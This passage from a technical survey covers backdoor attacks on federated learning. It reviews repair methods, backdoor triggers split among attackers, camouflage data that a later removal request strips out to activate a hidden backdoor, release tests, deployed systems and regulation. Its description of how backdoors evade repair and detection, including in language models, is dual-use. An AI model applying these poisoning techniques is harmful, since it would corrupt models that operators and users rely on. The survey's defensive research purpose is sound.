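For example, suppose a weight is 0.1 in the honest average, 0.9 in the malicious average and 0.4 in the global model. Its score is 0.8² × 0.4 = 0.256. A weight that is 0.50 in one average and 0.52 in the other, with a global value of 0.5, scores 0.0002. As published, the formula gives every negative weight a score of zero or less, so the server would rarely remove one. An operator should use the weight's absolute value, which fits Romandini and colleagues' aim of finding weights with a large magnitude.

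In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, between 30% and just under half of the clients were malicious. The server removed 10% to 12% of the weights in the selected layers when data were IID, and 3% to 5% when they were not. The attack success rate fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining.

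FedUP also limits the damage to the model if the operator removes an honest client by mistake. In four such tests, overall accuracy fell by at most two points, but accuracy on the removed client's own data fell by five to 15 points.

Relying on one round is also FedUP's main weakness. In the experiments, the attackers were still attacking when the server caught them, so their latest models differed from the honest ones in the weights that carried the backdoor. If they had planted the backdoor months earlier and then trained honestly, the server might have learned nothing about it from their latest models. FedUP is therefore better suited to a backdoor that the server catches during an attack than to one that a user reports later.

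### Subtracting the attackers' influence

If the server has the attackers' updates, it can try to undo them by moving the model in the opposite direction. Subtracting every malicious update is unreliable, because honest clients trained on the poisoned model afterwards and their updates depended on it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, instead estimate the general direction of the attack. Their method, called FAUN, works as follows:

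1. For each known attacker, the server averages the last ten updates, which smooths out differences between rounds.
2. It searches for a small additional change that, combined with this average, does the most harm to the model's performance on a small clean dataset. This is meant to capture the attack at its worst.
3. It averages the results for all the attackers and subtracts them from the global model, while also adding the honest clients' new updates. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for about ten rounds.
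4. The honest clients continue training normally, up to a total of 50 rounds.

The published formulas use inconsistent signs. They define an update as a gradient, which the server subtracts during normal training, so subtracting the attackers' updates again would repeat the attack. The method makes sense if the stored updates are weight changes. Anyone implementing it should settle the sign convention first.

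Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN on two image datasets and on AG News, a collection of news articles, where the trigger was a rare word.

| Dataset | Attack success before repair | After FAUN | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| AG News | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Main-task accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of the retrained model's in all three tests. On MNIST, two rounds of subtraction brought the attack success rate below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. Like FedUP, FAUN assumes that the attackers' recent updates resemble the ones that planted the backdoor.

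### Comparing the repairs

The residual success rates come from different datasets and attacks, so they aren't enough to rank the methods. Comparing each rate with a clean model's shows more clearly how much of the backdoor remains. In the test where FedUP left a rate of 5%, the retrained model's rate was 4%, so FedUP had removed almost all of the backdoor.

| Repair | What the server needs | Work for honest clients | Attack success before and after |
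| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | List of attackers | All rounds again | 100% to 1% on MNIST |
| FedRecover | List of attackers, all stored models and updates | About 12% of the rounds | 100% to 1% on MNIST |
| FedUP | List of attackers, the latest round's models | One to three rounds | 73–93% to 2–5% on CIFAR-10 |
| FAUN | List of attackers, their last ten updates, a little clean data | 50 rounds instead of 200 | 88.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 |
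| Pruning by clients' rankings or votes | A small validation set, or clients' test results | Ranking neurons and about ten rounds | 99.7% to 6.4% on Fashion-MNIST |

Zhao and colleagues compared several methods under the same conditions, with six malicious clients out of 20 and a backdoor on MNIST. FAUN took 124 seconds, Crab (which chooses a checkpoint to restart from) took 338, and retraining took 406. FedRecover took 744 seconds, longer than retraining, because the server has to compute all the estimates. FedRecover spares the phones work but doesn't necessarily give the operator a clean model sooner.

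All the methods in this comparison reduced the attack success rate to about 1% or less. Main-task accuracy varied more, at 97.8% after retraining, 97.3% after FAUN, 93.7% after Crab and 90.4% after FedRecover. In Cao and colleagues' own tests, FedRecover had matched retraining. One possible reason for the difference is that the clients in those tests sent a gradient from a single batch, while Zhao and colleagues' clients made five passes over their data, which makes updates harder to predict.

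An operator with some clean data could also fine-tune the poisoned model by training it a little further on that data. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover this way, and the model was much less accurate if the mix of classes in those examples was unrepresentative. Lian and colleagues found that fine-tuning with 100 pictures barely affected backdoors on CIFAR-10. In one set of tests, the attack success rate fell from 87.0% to 86.0%, while main-task accuracy fell by about five points.

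### Backdoors planted in pieces

Most tests of these repairs use the complete trigger, but several attackers can split a trigger among themselves. For example, if the trigger is four small bars, each attacker adds only one bar to its training pictures. Researchers had assumed the model would then learn to respond to the four bars together.

Lian and colleagues tested this in their 875 training runs, arranged in pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same clients, data and sequence of participants. In one, each of the four attackers trained on a single bar, and in the other, all four used the complete trigger.

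The models trained on pieces had learned several triggers. In the typical model, the most effective single bar worked 86% as often as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A single bar worked at least 80% of the time in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, and no model needed all four bars. Lian and colleagues also examined 15 published papers that had tested attacks or defences with divided triggers, and found that none had checked whether single pieces still worked.

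A repair could therefore disable the complete trigger while part of it still works. To test this, Lian and colleagues repaired 30 models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from the model. They pasted the reconstructed trigger onto 100 clean pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the model on these pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

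The single pieces became weaker along with the complete trigger. No model had a success rate below 20% for the complete trigger while a single piece still worked at least half the time. The pieces' position mattered a great deal. The table shows the complete trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, averaged over five pairs of runs.

| Position of the bars | Attackers trained on | Before repair | After repair |
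| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close together | Complete trigger | 87.0% | 20.9% |
| Close together | One bar each | 86.4% | 11.7% |
| In the four corners | Complete trigger | 85.7% | 35.4% |
| In the four corners | One bar each | 92.7% | 58.4% |

With the bars in the corners, the backdoor planted in pieces led by 23.0 points in attack success after the repair, compared with only about seven points before it. It led in all five pairs, by 13.0 to 47.7 points. The exact gap may not hold elsewhere, because Lian and colleagues tested only five pairs and one version of the repair. They don't know why corner pieces resist the repair better.

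In all 30 models, the reconstructed trigger worked at least 99% of the time before the repair. An operator who tested the repaired model only with that trigger could therefore think the repair had succeeded while the attackers' own trigger still worked more than half the time. It is safer to test with inputs that were not used in the repair, such as those from users' reports.

The operator should also test parts of the trigger. A trigger made of four pieces has 15 combinations to test, including each piece alone and all four together. In one configuration, the most effective single piece, a bar, worked 23.3% of the time after the repair, compared with 19.0% for the complete trigger. Testing only the complete trigger would have missed this stronger version. An operator who doesn't know how the attackers divided the trigger can divide it in several ways and test the resulting pieces.

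### When a removal request activates a backdoor

The methods that remove an attacker's influence from the model can also be used to remove an honest client's data. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, so a hospital may ask the operator to remove certain patients' data from the model. This kind of removal is called federated unlearning. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can use such a request to activate a hidden backdoor.

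The malicious client trains on two sets of pictures with the same trigger. One set has the attacker's chosen label, which teaches the model the backdoor. The other set, called the camouflage, has the correct labels, which teach the model to ignore the trigger. The two effects largely cancel out during training. The client then asks the server to remove the camouflage, and if the server complies, only the backdoor examples remain.

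Lu and colleagues simulated five institutions, one of them malicious. In the main test on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 21.6% of the time before the request and 99.3% of the time after the server retrained the model from scratch without the camouflage. FedEraser, a faster method that adjusts stored updates instead of repeating all the training, raised the rate to only 90.8% because it removes the camouflage less completely.

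The usual defences didn't help. When the server combined updates by taking their median, the trigger worked 6.6% of the time before the attacker's removal request and 96.3% afterwards. Neural Cleanse did not flag the attacker's class in the model before the request. It also missed an ordinary backdoor in the same setting and wrongly flagged a class in a clean model, so its failure isn't specific to this attack. Main-task accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.9% in the main test, too little to be a useful warning. A removal request from an honest client did not activate the backdoor and lowered its success rate to 10.2%.

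The way the attack works suggests several checks, though they still need testing:

1. **Find out what the client wants removed.** A request to delete a few hundred selected examples is riskier than a request to delete everything. If the server removes all of the client's data, the backdoor examples go along with the camouflage.
2. **Have an auditor inspect the examples at the client's premises.** If many of them share an unusual mark, the auditor should look for the same mark in the data that the client wants to keep.
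3. **Carry out the removal on a copy of the model.** The operator can then search both versions for triggers and compare their answers before replacing the old one.
4. **Put the new model through the same release test as a repaired one.** The operator shouldn't assume that it is safe because the old one was.

Deleting everything a client contributed doesn't fully solve the problem if attackers work together. One client could hold the backdoor examples and another the camouflage that hides the backdoor. If the second client then asked to withdraw entirely, removing its contribution could activate the backdoor. Excluding that client for an unrelated reason and retraining would have the same effect. An operator should therefore also test a model after removing a client that seemed harmless.

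None of this justifies ignoring a legitimate request. If the checks take time, the operator can immediately stop using the client's data in new rounds and delay only the release of the new model.

### Testing a repaired model before release

A repaired model needs to pass tests for the backdoor and for damage to its ordinary abilities. The limits in the table are invented examples, and an operator should choose stricter limits for a medical model than for a keyboard model.

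| Test | Example of a pass |
| --- | --- |
| Add the known trigger to 900 pictures that played no part in the repair | The attacker's label appears at most one percentage point more often than on the same pictures without the trigger |
| Repeat with parts of the trigger, in their original positions and elsewhere | The same limit for every version |
| Search the model for new triggers | No suspect class beyond those that a comparable clean model also shows |
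| Measure accuracy for each class and each client | No group loses more than two percentage points |
| Let honest clients train a copy for 100 rounds and repeat the trigger tests | The copy still passes |

The comparison with untouched pictures separates the backdoor from ordinary mistakes. If the model classifies 18 of the 900 pictures as birds without the trigger and 22 with it, the difference is 0.4 percentage points and the model passes. If the count with the trigger is 60, the difference is 4.7 points and it fails. Small tests can mislead. With no successes in 900 attempts, the operator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, but with none in 30, the limit is about 10%.

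False alarms add up when the operator tests many versions of the trigger, just as false flags add up over many rounds. If the model narrowly fails a test, the operator can repeat the test on new pictures before rejecting the model, but should decide on this rule before testing begins.

It is important to measure accuracy separately for each client because repairs can do the most harm to small groups, as FedUP did to the honest client it removed by mistake. Clients can run this test on their own data and report the results. The last test checks whether further training restores the backdoor, as happened when the attacker took part in Wu and colleagues' extra training. The tests need repeating after any later change to the model, such as compressing it to fit on a phone.

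If the operator has never found the trigger, it can only search for new triggers and test accuracy, and a model can pass both checks with its backdoor intact. The safest repair is then to retrain from scratch without the suspects. The operator should release the retrained model to a few users first and keep the old feature switch ready. If a retrained model still fails a trigger test, an attacker probably remains among the clients, or an honest client has poisoned data, and the operator has to go back to attribution before trying another repair.

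## What operators can enforce in deployed systems

Most of the penalties described so far work only if the server knows who its clients are and keeps a record of what they sent. Google's original system for training models on phones did neither by design. A consortium of drug companies knows its members well, but its server may not be able to see their individual updates. In both settings, the operator has far more control over who joins than over a participant who has already planted a backdoor.

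### Phones that take part anonymously

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android. Tens of thousands of phones may offer to take part at the same time, and the server typically picks a few hundred for each round. The phones are anonymous, so the server can't check a user's account. It relies instead on Android's remote attestation, which helps confirm that a phone and its app are genuine.

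Attestation makes it harder to join with a modified app or an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. It doesn't examine the data, so someone who types poisoned sentences into the genuine app on a genuine phone will pass. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a danger their design does not address, "content farms" that use many unmodified phones to steer a model.

The server also keeps very little evidence. It adds up the updates in memory and writes nothing about a round to permanent storage until it has combined them, so an intruder can't steal a log of individual updates. With secure aggregation, the updates stay encrypted even in memory. The system does record phone models, software versions and errors, without personal information. An operator could use these logs to find that a faulty version of the app coincided with a bad round, but not to identify which phones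 planted a backdoor.

To ban a phone, an operator would first have to decide what to attach the ban to. Even a ban on the device would be cheap to get round, since Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each.

| What the ban attaches to | How an attacker could return | Who else it could harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
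| The user's account | Open another account | Every user, since training would no longer be anonymous |
| The installed app | Reinstall it | Hardly anyone |
| The device | Buy another phone | Anyone who later buys the banned phone second-hand |
| A phone model or app version | Switch to another | Everyone else who uses it |

A ban from training would do the user little harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the model in training is separate from the one the phone uses, so a banned user's keyboard would keep working. Withholding new versions of the keyboard model would do more harm, but an attacker could get them on another phone, while an honest user banned by mistake might not have one.

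The operator can't make a suspected client return for another test either. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists limited control over participation as a common problem in large systems for phones, because devices train only when local conditions allow it.

Apple's system began as a way to evaluate and tune models on people's devices, and Apple added the training of neural networks later, according to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021). *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) argues that Gboard and Apple's assistant Siri are both protected well enough to keep out large numbers of fake clients. That protection doesn't help to identify a genuine phone that has planted a backdoor.

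### Training that the operator can't watch

Google has since built a system in which phones send encrypted training examples instead of updates. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it works:

1. The operator publishes the training program in a public log, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its examples and uploads them under a policy that lists the permitted programs.
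3. A key service gives the decryption keys only to permitted programs that run in trusted execution environments (sealed areas of a processor).
4. The program trains the model there, and the operator sees only the results that the program releases.

This limits what a malicious phone can do, because the phone no longer computes an update and so can't enlarge one or adjust its weights to get past a filter. It can still upload poisoned examples. Daly and colleagues designed the system for privacy, and their experiments measured privacy, speed and typing quality, not resistance to backdoors.

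The system also gives the operator little basis for penalising a client. For a Japanese keyboard model, it used 17.8 million uploads in 3,000 rounds of about 6,500 each, so it used each upload about 1.1 times on average. That is too few uses for a test such as FedMAST's, which follows each client over time.

The operator would have to plan any investigation in advance. A program that traces backdoors could read the uploads only if the policy had listed it before the phones sent them, and attackers could then study the program in the public log. The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and the operator spends six days collecting uploads, the programs have 24 days left to produce results, so the operator could not use them to investigate a complaint that arrives three months later.

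The operator can't repeat the suspicious rounds either. After a crash, the system resumes only from a point saved since it last released a model, because repeating an earlier round with new random noise would reveal more about people's data. The operator can still go back to an older released model, but can't restart the original run from there and leave out the suspect uploads.

The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. This could narrow down the suspects after a bad round. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this information too, since that would allow a stronger privacy guarantee.

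Google has good reasons to accept these limits. Training an English keyboard model this way took three weeks instead of two months, and the model did as well as the existing one in a live test. Its privacy budget, a measure of how much a model may reveal about any one person, was a third as large.

### Drug companies and hospitals

In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies trained a shared model on about 100 million measurements of how chemical compounds behave in laboratory tests. The data were trade secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) explains that each partner's role determined its permissions on the platform. An independent party audited the platform against security requirements the partners had set together, according to *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, a report on CORDIS, the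 European Union's research portal.

Such an audit can make it harder for a company to run altered training code, but it can't show whether a company deliberately mislabelled some of its compounds. Each company prepared its data on its own premises. A shared program checked for implausible values, and the companies removed the chemical structures and the names of the tests before the data reached the platform.

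Oldenhof and colleagues left backdoors out of their risk analysis. They argued that a company that manipulates its training data may lose more accuracy than its competitors do, so a company that needs a good model has no real incentive to attack. This argument is weaker for backdoors than for sabotage, because a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The network's design may have offered some protection, since the companies shared only the lower layers and kept their output layers private. An attacker therefore could not easily predict how a change would affect a competitor's results.

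The project's researchers used secure aggregation to hide each company's updates from the server because anyone with access to a single update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether the company had trained on a particular compound. An archive of updates kept as evidence against a cheating company would therefore also expose which compounds the nine honest companies had trained on.

Expelling a company from the consortium can also reveal which compounds it trained on. If tests on the combined model suggest that someone trained on a certain compound, and the signs disappear after one company leaves, the compound probably belonged to that company. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest allowing companies to join or leave only in groups, but this would make it hard to expel a single suspect. The consortium could instead restart training without the suspect, though members could still compare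 the old and new models.

One compromise is for each company to keep its own updates and let an independent auditor examine them after an alarm. The auditor could add up all the updates from a round and compare the sum with the total the server recorded. If the two don't match, at least one company has altered its copy, but the mismatch doesn't show which one. The auditor would see everyone's updates, so the companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

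Hospital federations can be larger. *OpenFL* describes the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, in which 71 clinical sites around the world trained a model to outline brain tumours. A smaller project, described in *Federated learning improves site performance in multicenter deep learning without data sharing*, trained a model on prostate scans from two universities and the US National Cancer Institute. The institutions had an agreement with NVIDIA to collaborate and share model weights, and each had its own ethics board's approval to analyse the scans.

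If an operator may need to penalise a hospital, their agreement should cover more than permission to share weights. It should provide for audits, suspensions and appeals, and settle who pays for retraining and whether an expelled hospital may keep using the last model it received. Without such terms, the operator may have no clear right to disconnect the hospital, even if it is technically able to.

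### What the software allows

The federated learning frameworks NVIDIA FLARE and Flower both let an administrator block a client. The table compares the controls described in NVIDIA FLARE's *System Command* and Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*.

| | NVIDIA FLARE | Flower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the block | The server removes the client and refuses later attempts to join | The client can't take part in current or future training |
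| Can the administrator undo it? | Yes, with one command | No |
| What the client keeps | Its certificate and start-up files | A key pair that the server no longer accepts |
| How the client can return | The administrator enables it again | It needs a new key pair |

NVIDIA FLARE can block a client reversibly, which suits a suspension while the operator investigates. The server saves the list of blocked clients, so a restart doesn't let them back in, and the server won't start if it can't read the list. Blocking a client doesn't revoke its certificate, so an operator who wants to expel the client permanently should also revoke the certificate.

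Flower blocks a client's old key permanently, but whether this keeps the client out depends on how the server authenticates clients. The Korean page of Flower's guide, *SuperNodes 인증하기*, describes two modes. In the automatic mode, the server checks a signature on every request but lets any client connect, so a blocked client could create new keys and return. In the other mode, a client with a new key pair can't connect until the administrator accepts it. The second mode is better for operators who want bans to last.

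Administrator accounts need protection as well, because someone with stolen credentials could block an honest hospital. NVFlare gives administrators keys and certificates when it sets up the federation.

These controls do little to help the operator decide whom to block. NVIDIA FLARE's administrator can change how much detail the server and clients log, but none of FLARE's system commands replays a client's training. Flower's signatures protect against "replay attacks", in which someone resends an old message, but this is unrelated to replaying training. To use FLForensics or a similar method, an operator has to arrange for the server to store updates and models.

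Daly and colleagues explain that OpenFL, the framework behind the brain tumour project, is also designed to run clients' code in trusted execution environments, so that the server can verify the code before accepting an update. This could catch a hospital that altered its training program, but not one that ran the approved program on poisoned scans.

Many frameworks also lack built-in defences against malicious updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms from industry and universities and found such defences in only three: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. All three offer Krum, a defence that sometimes strengthens an attack.

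Manuals and system descriptions explain what operators can do, but they don't record how often, if ever, an operator has barred a client for planting a backdoor. CORDIS's summary of MELLODDY mentions no penalty against a member, though a public summary might leave out a confidential dispute. The clearest written evidence of penalties in use comes from the public networks that confiscate deposits, and those networks mostly check whether participants did their work.

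### How many attackers are realistic

Penalties are worth less if attacks are unlikely to succeed. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have greatly exaggerated the danger by assuming, in leading attacks, that up to 25% of clients were malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only poison a phone's data, and 0.01% for those who break into phones and manipulate updates directly.

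Breaking into phones on a large scale is expensive. The attacker has to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app, which may require a team of skilled engineers. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

They tested attacks that lower general accuracy, against a server that used a plain average.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% manipulate their updates |
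| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of ten points on FEMNIST matters, but when the server used a robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences, such as a limit on the length of updates, are enough for production systems.

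They did not study backdoors, which need a much smaller change to the model. In the RoFL experiments, one malicious client among 30 needed about 75 rounds to plant a backdoor for a rare way of writing the digit 7, despite a limit on the length of updates. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, the same change to the model would take about 25,000 rounds, longer than the training runs that Daly and colleagues report. At 0.1%, it would take about 2,500 rounds, and Google trained its Japanese model for 3,000. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Google adds noise, but it suggests that realistic attackers might still plant a backdoor for phrases that hardly anyone types.

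A model for one language also has fewer clients than the whole keyboard app. For the Japanese model, 0.1% of the uploads would be 17,800. At $25 each, an attacker could buy that many phones for about $445,000 and wouldn't need to break into anyone else's. Buying in bulk might look suspicious, but a company or a government could afford it.

Later researchers disagree about how far the argument extends. Mozaffari and colleagues, who include one of the 2021 paper's authors, accept it for Gboard and Siri. They think apps built on third-party software are more exposed, since an attacker can run many fake clients on one computer. They also describe a mixed attack on devices such as cameras and routers, where the attacker takes over a few real clients and uses their data to make many fake ones more convincing. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack tested entirely within the ranges that earlier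 work gave for production systems.

Chen and colleagues extend the criticism to backdoors. They tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, clients selected at random, and no enlarged updates. Under these conditions, several attacks that had seemed strong became weaker or less stable, or damaged ordinary accuracy. They also calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected in a round.

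However, an attacker doesn't need four clients in every round. Lian and colleagues planted effective backdoors under random selection with four attackers among 100 clients, a share within the range Chen and colleagues consider practical. Random selection therefore makes backdoors less reliable but doesn't rule them out.

Some attackers don't need to control any clients. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studied language models trained on partly poisoned data. The backdoor worked more than 70% of the time when 2% of each affected client's data was poisoned. As in the ProtegoFed experiments, a penalty would fall on clients that had followed the protocol.

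When the clients are institutions, the percentage of attackers is not very informative, because one attacker in a federation of ten is already 10% of the clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) assumes up to eight attackers among 20 clients, whereas *XFED* (2026) considers large-scale collusion impractical, especially among institutions, and studies attackers who act separately. Separate attackers seem a better model for competing companies, but FoolsGold handles this kind of attack worst.

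Shejwalkar and colleagues think manipulated updates are unlikely to be a major risk among institutions, because the members have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. A contract deters a company only if the others can prove that it broke the terms, and secure aggregation can prevent them from proving it. A consortium should therefore arrange audits and decide what evidence to keep before it spends money on a system of fines.

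An operator of a phone keyboard has less reason to invest in penalties, because attestation, limits on each phone's influence and tests before release all work without identifying the attacker. They also protect against poisoned data on honest people's phones, which no penalty can deter.

### What regulators ask for

The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that covers both poisoned training data and malicious updates in federated learning. The taxonomy describes defences such as robust averaging rules and limits on updates, though NIST warns that attackers can get round them. It is voluntary guidance and does not oblige operators to use these defences or penalise clients.

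Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. A backdoor planted through poisoned data fits this description well. A member that edits its update directly fits less clearly, since it has permission to contribute and may not have touched any training data.

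Article 15 did not yet apply in December 2026. An amendment, which was in force by late July according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as another law firm explains in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 15 is in section 2. The new dates appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament updated in October 2026:

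| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products that Annex I covers | 2 August 2028 |

A bank that trains a credit model with other banks therefore has about a year to prepare. It can't yet follow an official European standard on poisoning, because by October 2026 standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, and that one covers quality management.

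Article 15 lets the company that provides the system choose which measures to take. It doesn't require the company to store clients' updates, identify attackers or fine them. A bank could respond to a backdoor by rejecting the model, restoring an older one and retraining, but it would still need enough evidence to decide which members could safely take part again.
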